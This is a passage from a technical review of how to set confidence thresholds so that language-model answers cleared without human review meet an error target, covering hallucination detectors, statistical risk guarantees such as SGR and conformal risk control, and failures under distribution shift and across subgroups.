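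Both of these scores looked good on a standard measure of calibration, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Their gap was 0.07, compared with 0.22 for the probe. But a detector that assigned 81% confidence to every answer would have a gap of zero on this test, even though it couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Rescaling the probe's scores reduced its gap to 0.006 without changing its coverage.

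The judging result is weak evidence about judges in general, because the judge was the same 2-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers. The study also leaves out methods that sample several answers, so it doesn't show how much semantic entropy would have cleared. The 62% doesn't apply to questions without a supplied passage. On the 164 TruthfulQA questions, about half of the answers were correct, and the probe had an AUROC of 0.62 with a margin of error that extended almost to chance. Both researchers work for the consulting company that funded the study. They used public models and data but haven't published their code, and the 62% would be more credible if someone else had reproduced it.

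### The same probe on six other question sets

Alves and Vermeersch then applied the probe, without retraining it, to 8,724 questions from six other collections. All six supply a passage, as SQuAD does, but their passages include film plots, school textbooks and biomedical abstracts. Gemma answered 65% of the questions correctly, and the probe's AUROC on the pooled answers was 0.83.

The probe's coverage at 5% risk fell to 20.7%, a third of the earlier figure, even with a new threshold chosen on the new answers. Keeping its default threshold of 0.5 raised the error rate among the cleared answers from 5% to 12%. The two-normal model predicts 20% coverage, so the lower accuracy and lower AUROC together are enough to explain the drop. No other detector cleared more than 0.4%.

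The six collections behind the pooled figure differ widely. On one that asks for simple facts from short sentences, Gemma was right 82% of the time and the probe had an AUROC of 0.90. On DROP, whose questions often require comparing or counting things in the passage, the figures were 50% and 0.76. With these values, the two-normal model gives 72% coverage at 5% risk for the first collection and about 1% for DROP. The first collection supplied almost a quarter of the questions, so most of the answers the probe cleared may have come from it. A company whose customers ask questions like those in DROP would probably clear almost no answers with this probe and model.

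### Models that check their own answers

Asking a model to judge its own answer worked much better in a multiple-choice test. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Phalod took the option with the highest average log-probability per token as each model's answer, then gave the model the question and that answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The confidence score was the probability the model assigned to "True", which avoids the ties that spoiled the written probabilities in the Gemma test.

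The largest improvement came from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on ARC-Challenge, where it chose the right option 60% of the time. With the average log-probability as the score, the operator could clear 0.9% of the answers at 10% risk. With the self-check, this rose to 46.3%, and the AUROC rose from 0.555 to 0.886. Phalod does not report coverage at 5% risk. The two-normal model predicts 47% coverage at 10% risk, close to the measured 46.3%, so its prediction of 30% at 5% risk is a reasonable guess if Qwen2.5 makes few confident errors.

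This comparison overstates the self-check's advantage, however, because the average log-probability is a very weak score on these questions. Phalod also tried the *total* log-probability of each option, which needs no second step, and it cleared 33.4% at 10% risk. Part of the improvement comes from choosing better answers. At 80% coverage, the total log-probability had an error rate of 23.5%, so 61.2% of all answers were both cleared and correct, compared with the 60.2% that the average got right with none withheld. Phalod ran the self-check only on answers chosen by the average. Running it on those chosen by the total might clear more than 46%.

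On TruthfulQA, the self-check was of almost no use for clearing. These figures are the coverages at 10% risk for the same Qwen model:

| Score | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Total log-probability | 33.4% | 11.8% |
| Self-check | 46.3% | 0.3% |

A model that has learned a misconception behind these questions will probably repeat it when asked to check. Phalod gives a similar explanation but warns that the two sets differ in other ways too. For the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, the self-check had an AUROC of 0.363 on TruthfulQA, so it tended to give wrong answers higher confidence than correct ones. A smaller Qwen model's AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.620 when Phalod reworded one sentence of the prompt.

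A model's ability to check itself doesn't depend on size alone. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did worse than chance on both sets with the standard prompt. Phalod chose all the thresholds using the test answers, so these coverages are also best cases.

### Larger models as citation checkers

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested much larger models as detectors, which had to classify individual bibliography entries as real or hallucinated. The test set mixes real entries with fabricated or altered ones. Some of these pair real authors with an invented title, and others change one or two words in a real title. The paper reports the share of hallucinated entries that each detector flagged and the share of real entries that it flagged by mistake.

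An operator could clear the entries that a checker doesn't flag. In the main public part of the collection, 54% of the 1,119 entries are hallucinated, which gives the following coverages and risks:

| Checker | Hallucinations flagged | Real entries flagged | Entries cleared | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 72% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 48% | 26% |
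| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 44% | 12% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 26% | 7% |
| *bibtex-updater*, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 45% | 1% |

The first three models answered from memory, and none meets a 5% target at this operating point. Gemini 2.5 Pro misses it by far the most, although it wrongly flags the fewest real papers. Database searches helped GPT-5.1 find more hallucinations, but it also tended to flag a real paper if even one database had no record of it.

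The last row shows a two-step system in which a program called *bibtex-updater* looks up each entry and passes only the unclear cases to Claude. In the main comparison, only systems that combine this program with a language model would meet the 5% target. But Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results as an upper bound and don't rank it against the others.

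Kim and colleagues expect far fewer hallucinations in real submissions, around 2% of citations. An operator who accepts errors in up to 5% of citations could then clear every citation without review. Kim and colleagues worry more about false accusations, because most flags would be wrong at a 2% hallucination rate and a person has to check each one.

False flags are an even greater concern if the unit is a whole reference list. Suppose a paper has 40 citations, all of them real, and the checker's mistakes are independent. The probability that Claude Opus 4.7 would flag none of them is 0.846⁴⁰, or about 0.1%, so practically every paper would go to a reviewer. With the two-step system, the probability is 0.963⁴⁰, or 22%. Mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because a checker that doesn't recognise one recent paper may not recognise others. Even so, a checker that clears 44% of entries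 could clear hardly any papers.

Checkers that run on a commercial service can also change without notice. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of the real entries when Kim and colleagues tested it in May 2026, and 15.4% in September under the same name.

### Frontier models and long answers

None of these five studies measures coverage at 5% risk for a frontier model or for long answers. Four of them use models with at most 9 billion parameters and answers that are a few words long or chosen from a list. The fifth, the citation test, includes larger models, but its main comparison gives one operating point per checker instead of a curve, and a bibliography entry is much easier to check than a page of text.

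A frontier model would answer more of the SQuAD questions correctly than Gemma 2 does, and if it got 95% right, an operator with a 5% error target wouldn't need a detector for them. Results from small models are a poor guide to how larger models would do on harder questions. Phillips and colleagues warn that larger models may fail in different ways, and Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors don't become rarer as models grow. Maximum coverage is also lower for long answers, because they contain more claims. Phillips and colleagues leave open whether a probe would complement entropy on long answers, as it sometimes does on short ones.

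Customers of closed frontier models usually can't use the probe, the only detector in the Gemma test that cleared more than a quarter of the answers at 5% risk, because they can't see the model's hidden states. Some services don't return token probabilities either, so their customers must rely on repeated sampling, a judge or a classifier that uses only the text.

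## How is a threshold chosen so that the 5% target holds on new output?

Phillips and colleagues used the simplest method, which is to choose the largest threshold at which selective risk on a set of labelled answers is at most 5%. The risk at that threshold is often higher on new answers.

### Why the simple rule overshoots

For the same detector, with an AUROC of 0.85, and the same generator, with a base error rate of 20%, the threshold with a true risk of exactly 5% clears 54% of the output in the two-normal model. Out of 1,000 labelled answers, it clears about 540, of which 27 are wrong on average. The chance of seeing 27 errors or fewer is 55%. In those cases, the simple rule selects this threshold or a higher one, and every higher threshold has a true risk above 5%. Other samples can overshoot too, because the jagged curve may dip back to 5% at a higher threshold. An operator who follows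 this rule therefore misses the target at least half the time.

The size of the miss depends on the number of labels. Suppose the sample happens to contain 22 errors below that threshold instead of 27, one standard deviation fewer. The operator raises the threshold until the observed risk reaches 5%, but the true risk is then about 5.9%. With 100 labelled answers, a shortfall of one standard deviation gives a true risk of about 7.4%. With more than 10,000 labels, as Alves and Vermeersch had, the miss would be much smaller. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also warns that estimates of selective risk become unstable when a threshold clears very few answers.

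### Certifying a single threshold

To allow for luck, the operator can compare the target with an upper bound on the true risk instead of the observed risk. Suppose the operator fixes one threshold before looking at any labels, and it clears n calibration answers, of which e are wrong. If the answers are independent draws from the same source as the new ones, e follows a binomial distribution. The upper bound b is the solution of

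Σ (n choose j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, e

The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, b, is the error rate at which e or fewer errors would occur with probability δ. The true risk exceeds b in at most a fraction δ of calibration samples, so with δ = 5% the operator has 95% confidence that the true risk is no higher than b.

If none of the cleared answers is wrong, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. Getting b down to 5% requires 0.95ⁿ to be at most 0.05, so the operator needs at least 59 cleared answers with no errors, 93 with one error, or 124 with two. Among 540 cleared answers, the operator can accept up to 18 errors, an observed risk of 3.3%. If the true risk were 5%, the chance of 18 or fewer errors would be 4.1%, while the chance of 19 or fewer would be 6.4%, which is above δ.

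Some methods use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a simpler bound:

b = e/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

This formula is much too loose for a 5% target. It requires 600 cleared answers with no errors, ten times as many as the exact bound, so it could not certify 5% with 540 cleared answers even if all of them were correct.

### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

An operator usually wants to try several thresholds, and each additional test is another chance to be fooled by a lucky sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv addressed this in their 2017 algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR). Given m labelled answers, a target risk and a failure probability δ, it works as follows:

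1. Sort the answers by risk score.
2. Set the threshold at the middle answer, so that it clears half of them.
3. Count the errors among the cleared answers and compute the binomial bound, using δ/k instead of δ. Here k is log₂ m, rounded up, which is the number of steps in the search.
4. If the bound is below the target, try a threshold that clears more. Otherwise, try one that clears fewer. Each step halves the remaining range.
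5. After k steps, return the last threshold tested, together with its bound.

Under the accompanying theorem, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true risk is within the bound at every threshold the search tested. Dividing δ by k, the number of search steps, makes each test stricter. With 1,000 labelled answers the search takes ten steps, so a δ of 5% gives each step a failure probability of 0.5%. Certifying a 5% risk then takes 104 cleared answers without an error instead of 59.

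The detector in our example would probably fail this search. The first step clears 500 answers, and a typical sample has 22 errors among them, but the limit is 12. The second step clears 250 answers with five errors, against a limit of four, and the third clears 125 with one error, against a limit of zero. Later thresholds clear too few answers to pass even without errors. The search ends with a threshold that clears one answer and, if that answer is correct, a bound of 99.5%. The theorem still holds, because it applies to the bound that SGR returns and not to the operator's target. The operator therefore has to check that the bound is below 5%.

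The binary search can also miss a threshold that would pass, because selective risk can rise and fall as the threshold moves (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024, *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*). For example, if the threshold that clears 250 answers fails, the search never tries one that clears 300.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on images with δ set to 0.1%. For CIFAR-10, they used about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to test it. At the 5% target, the network classified 96.0% of the test images and got 4.9% of those wrong. They ran 38 combinations of dataset, network and target, and the test risk was below the reported bound every time. The 38 results are not independent, because they used the same images for all of a network's targets.

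However, the reported bounds are tighter than the formula allows. In the CIFAR-10 run with the 5% target, 4.54% of roughly 4,800 cleared calibration images were wrong. Dividing the 0.1% failure probability by 13 steps and solving the binomial equation gives a bound of about 5.8%, but the paper reports 4.91%. A bound of 4.91% would have a failure probability of about 12% even for a single threshold. The thresholds gave error rates close to their targets on a large test set, but the results don't support the claimed 99.9% confidence. Meeting the 5% target with a correctly computed bound would have required an observed risk of about 3.8%. Going by the neighbouring results, the network could have achieved that at about 94% coverage, so the guarantee would have reduced coverage only slightly.

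### Thresholds that depend on the labels

The proof also has a gap, because it applies the binomial bound at every step as though the threshold had been fixed in advance, while SGR takes its thresholds from the calibration set. Jürgens and colleagues, who restate SGR for their work on molecules, also give the bound for a fixed threshold.

Using the middle risk score as the first threshold does practically no harm, because finding it requires no labels. The later thresholds do depend on labels. If the first 500 answers pass, the search next tries 750, which include the same 500 already found to contain few errors, so the second error count is not a fresh binomial sample. A strict correction would have to cover every threshold the search might have reached, up to 1,000, and not only the ten it tried.

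The ten-way correction is still enough if the true risk crosses 5% only once as the threshold rises. A search that made no mistakes would pass every threshold it tested with a true risk of up to 5% and fail the rest. If the real search wrongly fails a good threshold, it moves on to stricter ones, which are all good too. It can therefore certify a bad threshold only by wrongly passing one on the error-free search's path. There are at most ten of those, each with a 0.5% chance of passing, so the total chance of certifying a bad threshold is at most 5%. However, Geifman and El-Yaniv state their theorem for any confidence score, including scores for which the true risk crosses the target several times.

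*SIFT* (2026), a method for checking whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful, uses a version of SGR that spreads the failure probability over all candidate thresholds. This closes the gap, but the certificate is asymptotic, so its stated confidence is exact only in the limit of a very large calibration set.

### Testing a preset list

The operator can avoid the problem by listing the thresholds before looking at the calibration labels. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a general method. For each threshold on the list, the operator tests the hypothesis that its true risk is above the target. The p-value is the chance of seeing that few errors or fewer if the risk were exactly 5%. For 18 errors among 540 cleared answers, it is 0.041. A threshold passes if its p-value is low enough.

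With N thresholds on the list, the simplest correction is to require a p-value of at most δ/N, known as the Bonferroni correction. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that passes then meets the target, and the operator can use whichever of them clears the most. This table shows what the correction costs for a target of 5% and 95% confidence:

| Thresholds on the list | Highest p-value allowed | Cleared answers needed if none is wrong | Errors allowed among 540 |
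|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 59 | 18 (3.3%) |
| 10 | 0.005 | 104 | 14 (2.6%) |
| 125 | 0.0004 | 153 | 11 (2.0%) |
| 1,001 | 0.00005 | 194 | 9 (1.7%) |

With the Bonferroni correction, a list of 1,001 thresholds needs only about three times as many error-free answers as a single threshold. But the correction ignores the correlation between the p-values of nearby thresholds, which clear almost the same answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore prefer *fixed-sequence testing*. The operator starts at a strict threshold, moves through the list in order and stops at the first p-value above δ. No correction is needed, because the operator can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. This holds even if the risk rises and falls along the list.

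The result depends heavily on which threshold the operator tests first. If the first threshold clears 59 answers, a single error ends the search, which would happen 45% of the time even with a true risk of 1%. If it clears 200, the operator can accept four errors, and a threshold with a true risk of 1% passes 95% of the time. When Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet with a target of 15%, they skipped every threshold that cleared fewer than 25 of the 5,000 calibration images. For a 5% target, that minimum would have to be higher.

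Another option is to split the labelled answers in two, choose a threshold on the first part and test only that threshold on the second. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared this with the Bonferroni correction. The study used Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to decide when to accept a language model's answer to a mathematics problem. The acceptance rule had 125 possible settings, the target was 15%, and there were 151 calibration problems. Over 20 random divisions of the data, the Bonferroni correction never certified a setting, while splitting the data did so 12 times.

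The rule accepted about 21% of the problems, or roughly 32 of the 151. That is too few for the Bonferroni correction, which at a 15% target requires 49 accepted answers without an error. A single test requires only 19. With a better tool for translating problems into Lean, the rule accepted about 48% of the problems, and the Bonferroni correction succeeded in 17 of the 20 divisions.

An operator who splits the data should use the first part to pick a threshold whose measured risk is well below 5%. The simple rule tends to pick thresholds with a true risk near 5%, and a threshold with a true risk of exactly 5% passes the test on the second part at most 5% of the time.

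The third approach computes a band that lies above the whole curve with 95% probability, so that any threshold can be chosen from it. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this and found it performed poorly. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) recommends estimating the band by simulating how the errors at neighbouring thresholds vary together. When the risk changes smoothly, this can give a much tighter band than the Bonferroni correction.

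### COIN and the confidence-interval rule

Two recent methods apply these bounds to language models without correcting for the number of thresholds. *COIN*, by Wang, Duan and colleagues, computes either the exact bound or Hoeffding's bound and takes the largest threshold where the bound is within the target, provided it is also within the target at every stricter threshold. No correction is needed because every stricter threshold must also pass, as in fixed-sequence testing. The paper instead justifies omitting the correction on the grounds that risk typically rises with the threshold.

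Taken literally, though, the definition never clears anything. It starts at the strictest threshold, which clears a single answer, and even if that answer is correct, the upper bound on the risk is 95%. The operator has to start at a threshold that clears enough answers for the bound to fall to 5%, and must choose it without looking at the labels.

Wang and colleagues compared COIN with conformal alignment, an earlier method that trains a separate model to predict which answers are correct and compares each new answer with the whole calibration set. On multiple-choice questions answered by Qwen2.5-14B, COIN cleared 85% of the correct answers at a 15% target, 36 percentage points more than conformal alignment.

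Part of that gap may come from the scoring. Wang and colleagues set the share to zero in any trial where the test error rate exceeded the target. Conformal alignment guarantees only that the error rate meets the target on average, so the rate can exceed the target in many trials without violating the guarantee. The same scoring would explain why, in one comparison, COIN scored 0.92 with Hoeffding's bound and only 0.79 with the exact bound, which would otherwise be impossible. Hoeffding's bound is always looser, so on the same data it can't lead to a higher threshold. It can score better only because it keeps the error rate further below the target, so fewer trials are set to zero.

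The second method is the confidence-interval rule from Dong and Shinnou's *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (July 2026). Their theorem is sound, but it covers a preset list of K thresholds with a failure probability of δ/K for each. It doesn't cover the algorithm they ran, which tests every risk score in the calibration set, uses the full δ each time, continues after failures and returns the largest threshold that passed. They describe this as fixed-sequence testing, which would require stopping at the first failure. They acknowledge that the exact guarantee is "most cleanly stated for a pre-specified finite grid".

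The effect is probably small, because a threshold whose error rate is far above the target would pass only with a very lucky sample. The reported results can't confirm this, because they give the average test error over 100 random splits, while the guarantee concerns how often the error exceeds the target. For Qwen2.5-14B on the multiple-choice questions, the test error averaged 4.4% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If the test errors followed a bell curve, about one split in six exceeded 5%, although some of those may be due to chance in the test half rather than a bad threshold.

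### Guarantees that hold on average

All the methods so far except conformal alignment aim for a guarantee that holds with high probability: at most 5% of calibration sets should lead to a threshold whose true risk is above the target. A weaker guarantee limits only the average risk across calibration sets. If half of all possible calibration sets lead to a risk of 2% and the other half to 8%, the average is 5% and the weaker guarantee holds, but an operator who calibrates once has an even chance of running at 8%.

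*Conformal risk control* gives a guarantee of this weaker kind. For a limit α on the share of all answers that are both cleared and wrong, the operator takes the largest threshold for which

(cleared errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is now the size of the whole calibration set. With 1,000 answers and a limit of 5%, this allows 49 cleared errors, just one fewer than the simple rule would. The minimum is 19 labelled answers, with no cleared errors. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that the average runs over both the calibration data and the new answer.

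The proof requires a loss that can only move in one direction as the threshold changes. Generalized risk meets this condition because raising the threshold never removes an error that was already cleared. Selective risk can move both ways, and in the 20-answer example it fell from 8.3% to 6.7%. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the method can miss its target by an arbitrary amount with such a loss.

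One workaround replaces the risk at each threshold with the highest risk at any stricter threshold, so that the curve can only rise. With selective risk, if the answer with the lowest risk score is wrong, the curve starts at 100% and stays there, and the operator can clear nothing. *Conformal Risk Control* notes that forcing the loss to move in one direction works well only if it nearly does so already. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) points out that adjusting the whole curve gives lower values than adjusting each answer's loss separately, but only the separate adjustment includes the finite-sample correction.

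*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two parts. The first shows that a one-directional loss makes the choice of threshold stable, and the second shows that stability is enough to control the risk. A method that is stable for some other reason could therefore have a similar guarantee, but that guarantee would still hold only on average.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied conformal risk control to language models and called the method *conformal abstention*. They sampled ten extra answers from Gemini Pro, asked the model how many of them agreed with its main answer, and withheld the main answer if too few did. Their target limits generalized risk. With the detector in our example, a 5% limit of this kind would allow 68% coverage, at which 7.4% of the cleared answers are wrong.

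Their own results show the difference. They also tried log-probability as the confidence score on a set of questions about schedules, with a 10% target and 3,200 calibration answers. On average, 8.4% of all questions received a wrong answer, which was within the target. But the system answered only 78% of the questions, so about 10.8% of the answers it gave were wrong.

A guarantee on average risk implies only a very weak high-probability guarantee. If the average risk is at most 5%, the risk can be 10% or more in at most half of all calibrations, and there is no useful limit at 95% confidence. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by dividing the calibration set into three parts, choosing a threshold on each and using the strictest. This limits the risk to 2.7 times the target with 95% confidence, so an operator would have to aim for 1.8% to guarantee 5%. The researchers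 left the method out of their experiments because it withholds so many answers.

They tested three other high-probability methods instead, and some of the results look wrong. With 300 calibration answers and the same 10% target, one of these methods had an average test risk of about 11% with each of the three confidence scores. The highest average in that set of results was 12.3%. If the risk had stayed within 10% in 95% of calibrations, the average could hardly have exceeded 10.1%. The higher averages suggest an error in calculating the bound or choosing the threshold.

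### What the guarantee costs in coverage

With a large calibration set, the average guarantee barely reduces the share of answers cleared. In the schedule test, using the agreement score, conformal risk control and the simple rule both cleared 88% of the answers with 3,200 labels. With 100 labels, conformal risk control cleared 85% and the simple rule cleared 92%.

A high-probability guarantee on selective risk reduces coverage more. In the two-normal example, an operator who knew the true curve could clear 54%. With 1,000 labelled answers and one preset threshold, the operator would have to clear only about 37%, where the true risk is 3.0%, to have slightly better than even odds of passing. With 10,000 labels, a threshold that clears 50% has about the same odds. SGR would typically clear about 48% with 10,000 labels but would usually certify nothing with 1,000.

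Dong and Shinnou report coverage at a 5% target for seven models that answered trivia questions, with semantic entropy as the risk score. They calibrated on half of the questions and tested on the other half. These are the results with the exact bound, averaged over the splits in which some threshold passed:

| Model | Base error rate | Splits with no threshold (of 100) | Coverage | Error rate among cleared test answers |
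|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 0 | 71.6% | 4.2% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 11.8% | 0 | 67.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 0 | 62.1% | 4.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 11.6% | 0 | 56.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 4 | 39.0% | 3.7% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 99 | 29.9% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 34 | 23.8% | 3.8% |

An answer counted as correct if its wording was similar enough to the reference, and the bound limits only errors defined by that rule. The four models that always passed had test errors of about 4%, so the bound left about one percentage point of the permitted risk unused. Judging by their coverage at a 10% target, using that point would have added roughly four to eight points of coverage. With Hoeffding's bound, six of the seven models had no passing threshold in any split. The seventh, Llama, passed in 48 splits, with coverage of 53.4%.

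The Vicuna 7B result shows a weakness in the guarantee. Only one split in 100 produced a threshold, and its test error was 5.7%, above the target. On the multiple-choice questions, Vicuna 13B produced a threshold in 14 splits, with an average test error of 5.5%. These results are compatible with 95% confidence because a calibration that returns no threshold counts as a success. If only five calibrations in 100 return a threshold, all five could have error rates above the target without breaking the guarantee.

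Each new calibration set gives a bad threshold another chance of up to 5% to pass. An operator who labels a fresh set after each failure and stops at the first success could have as much as a 40% chance of certifying a bad threshold within ten attempts. If a system only just passes after several failures, the operator therefore has reason to doubt the certificate. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the operator would have to decide in advance how many attempts to allow and divide that 5% among them, as with a list of thresholds.

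## When does a threshold that passed its test stop holding?

Every guarantee in the previous section assumes that new answers come from the same distribution as the calibration set. In practice, users must keep asking the same mix of questions, each kind of question must stay as hard as it was, and the operator must not change the generator or the detector. If any of these conditions fails, the guarantee no longer applies, although the threshold may still work. Phillips and colleagues explicitly state that they offer no guarantee under such a shift.

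### A new mix of questions

Suppose a company's customers ask about billing and tax equally often. At the chosen threshold, the system clears 80% of the billing answers, of which 2% are wrong, and 40% of the tax answers, of which 11% are wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, it clears 400 on billing with 8 errors and 200 on tax with 22 errors, so the selective risk is 30/600, or 5%. When tax returns are due, the share of tax questions rises to 80%. The clearance and error rates for each topic stay the same, but out of 1,000 answers the system now clears 160 on billing with about 3 errors and 320 on tax with about 35, so the selective risk rises to 8%.

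This is called *covariate shift*. How often each question is asked changes, but the chance of error on any given question stays the same. The chance of error on a given question can also change. If the company changes its refund policy and the generator keeps describing the old one, answers that used to be right are now wrong, and their risk scores may not change. Either kind of shift can raise the base error rate, and with it the risk at a fixed threshold.

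Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, were to their knowledge the first to study this problem in language processing. They trained BERT, an early language model, on SQuAD and tested it on mixtures of SQuAD questions and questions from another collection. With its highest probability as the confidence score, the model could answer 48% of the questions at 20% risk and 21% at 10% risk. A perfect detector would have reached 75% and 67%. The model was overconfident on unfamiliar material. Answers it gave a probability of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere. A single threshold therefore accepted too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions.

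Kamath and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict the errors, using examples from SQuAD and from a third collection that was not in the test. This raised coverage to 56% at 20% risk and 29% at 10%. The gain almost disappeared when the test contained only one kind of question, so the classifier mostly helped by making scores comparable across kinds of question. These coverages come from the test curves, so they don't show whether a threshold set on old questions would have held on new ones.

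*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether certified thresholds still hold when the test data change, using language models that pick from a list of options instead of writing free text. The study certified thresholds at 90% confidence on six tasks, then applied them to nine altered test sets, some with new subjects and others with different answer frequencies or reworded options. Three training runs gave 27 tests per model. At a 5% risk target, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a learned risk score cleared 50.5% of the answers on average, but its risk exceeded the target in seven of the 27 tests. At a 10% target, its risk was too high in three tests, and that of a 0.6-billion-parameter model in five. When the model's highest probability was used as the score instead, those counts rose to five for the larger model and 15 for the smaller one.

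After a simulated stream of questions switched to MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, 16% of the larger model's cleared answers and 27% of the smaller model's were wrong, against a target of 10%. Saeed and colleagues also removed the correct option from some multiple-choice questions, so every possible answer was wrong. The larger model still cleared its answers to about 83% of these questions. A system that answers from a company's documents might also clear wrong answers when the relevant document is missing.

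### When the average holds and a group fails

In the billing example, 11% of the cleared tax answers were wrong although the overall risk was 5%. *DELISTBENCH* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more extreme case. The benchmark, published in August 2026, tests whether language models with web search can fill gaps in financial databases. Each of its 1,200 records names a security and its exchange. The model has to establish whether the security's delisting (removal from the exchange) had been formally announced by the end of 2020, and if so, when and why. The delisting had been announced by then in 400 records and was announced later in another 400. In the remaining 400, the security was still listed in August 2026.

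For each system, Yao and colleagues trained a risk model on 600 records to predict errors from signals such as the system's stated confidence, the number of citations and the length of the answer. They set the threshold on another 300 records, using the simple rule with a 5% target, and tested it on the last 300. Of these, 95 involved a real event, and an answer for those records counted as correct only if it got the status, the exact date and the broad reason right.

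| System | Records cleared | Selective risk | Real events cleared | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 218 (72.7%) | 3.7% | 18 | 8 (44%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 197 (65.7%) | 2.5% | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 177 (59.0%) | 6.8% | 17 | 12 (71%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 106 (35.3%) | 2.8% | 3 | 2 (67%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83 (27.7%) | 1.2% | 2 | 1 (50%) |

GPT-5.6 Luna missed the 5% target, but a shift probably isn't the reason, because the calibration and test records come from the same benchmark. A threshold with a true risk of exactly 5% would produce 12 or more errors among 177 cleared records about one time in six. The simple rule also tends to pick thresholds that are slightly too high.

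Across the five systems, 28 of the 49 cleared records with a real event were wrong, compared with one of the 732 other cleared records. The event groups are small, so the individual percentages are rough, but the difference is far too large to be chance. A likely explanation is that a model answers "no" when it fails to find an announcement, and this looks just like the correct "no" it gives for most records. Gemini 3.6 Flash missed 7% of the real events in the whole benchmark. At that rate, it would miss about seven of the 95 in the test set, close to its eight cleared errors, though some of those eight could be wrong dates instead.

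Yao and colleagues recommend clearing low-risk "no" answers and checking "yes" answers more closely. If most of the cleared errors are missed events, the closer checks would not catch them, because the model answered "no" in those cases.

The overall risk also depends on how common real events are. Gemini 3.6 Flash cleared 19% of the records with an event and 98% of the rest. If these rates stayed the same and 40% of the records had an event, the overall risk would be 5.1%, just above the target. If only 5% had one, which is probably closer to a real database, coverage would rise to 94% and the risk would fall to 0.4%. Despite this low overall risk, 44% of the cleared records with an event would still be wrong.

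### What a threshold for each group costs

An operator can protect a group by giving it its own threshold. If the risk is at most 5% in every group, it is also at most 5% for any mix of those groups, so the rush of tax questions could not raise it above 5%. Coverage would be lower in that example, because the threshold for tax answers has to come down until their risk drops from 11% to 5%.

The operator must know which group an answer belongs to before clearing it. Groups can therefore be defined by topic or customer type, but not by whether a record contains a real event, because that is what the system is used to determine. For a group of that kind, the operator can only measure the risk afterwards, on labelled records.

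Each group also needs its own calibration labels. Certifying 5% risk with 95% confidence requires at least 59 cleared answers without an error, or 104 per group if that confidence must hold for ten groups at once. In the two-normal example, 1,000 labels were enough to certify about 37% coverage. Ten groups with the same error rate would need about 10,000 labels in total to reach that coverage in each, before correcting for the ten tests.

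Rare groups require more labeling. Gemini 3.6 Flash cleared 19% of the real events, so it takes about 310 events to get 59 cleared ones. If one record in 20 involves an event, someone has to label roughly 6,200 randomly chosen records. Even then, the group could be certified only if all 59 were correct, and in the test almost half of the cleared events were wrong.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate which group an input belongs to, so the operator doesn't have to know the group. In a hallucination-detection test, the standard and adapted methods both came close to their target recall, and the adapted one varied less. However, the adapted method's guarantee depends on how well calibrated the classifier is, and guaranteeing recall doesn't limit the share of cleared answers that are wrong. Saeed and colleagues similarly gave each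 input the threshold of the known task it most resembled, or a stricter threshold if it resembled none. This made almost no difference to the number of missed targets.

### Whether one ranking works across groups

Separate thresholds can also lower the error rate at the same coverage if a model is more overconfident in some groups than in others. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) has data on this from content moderation, where models decided whether to flag texts from seven collections as harmful. Hu compared clearing the most confident half of all decisions with clearing the most confident half within each collection.

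| Model | Risk, ranked together | Risk, ranked by collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 24.7% | 19.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.2% | 29.9% |

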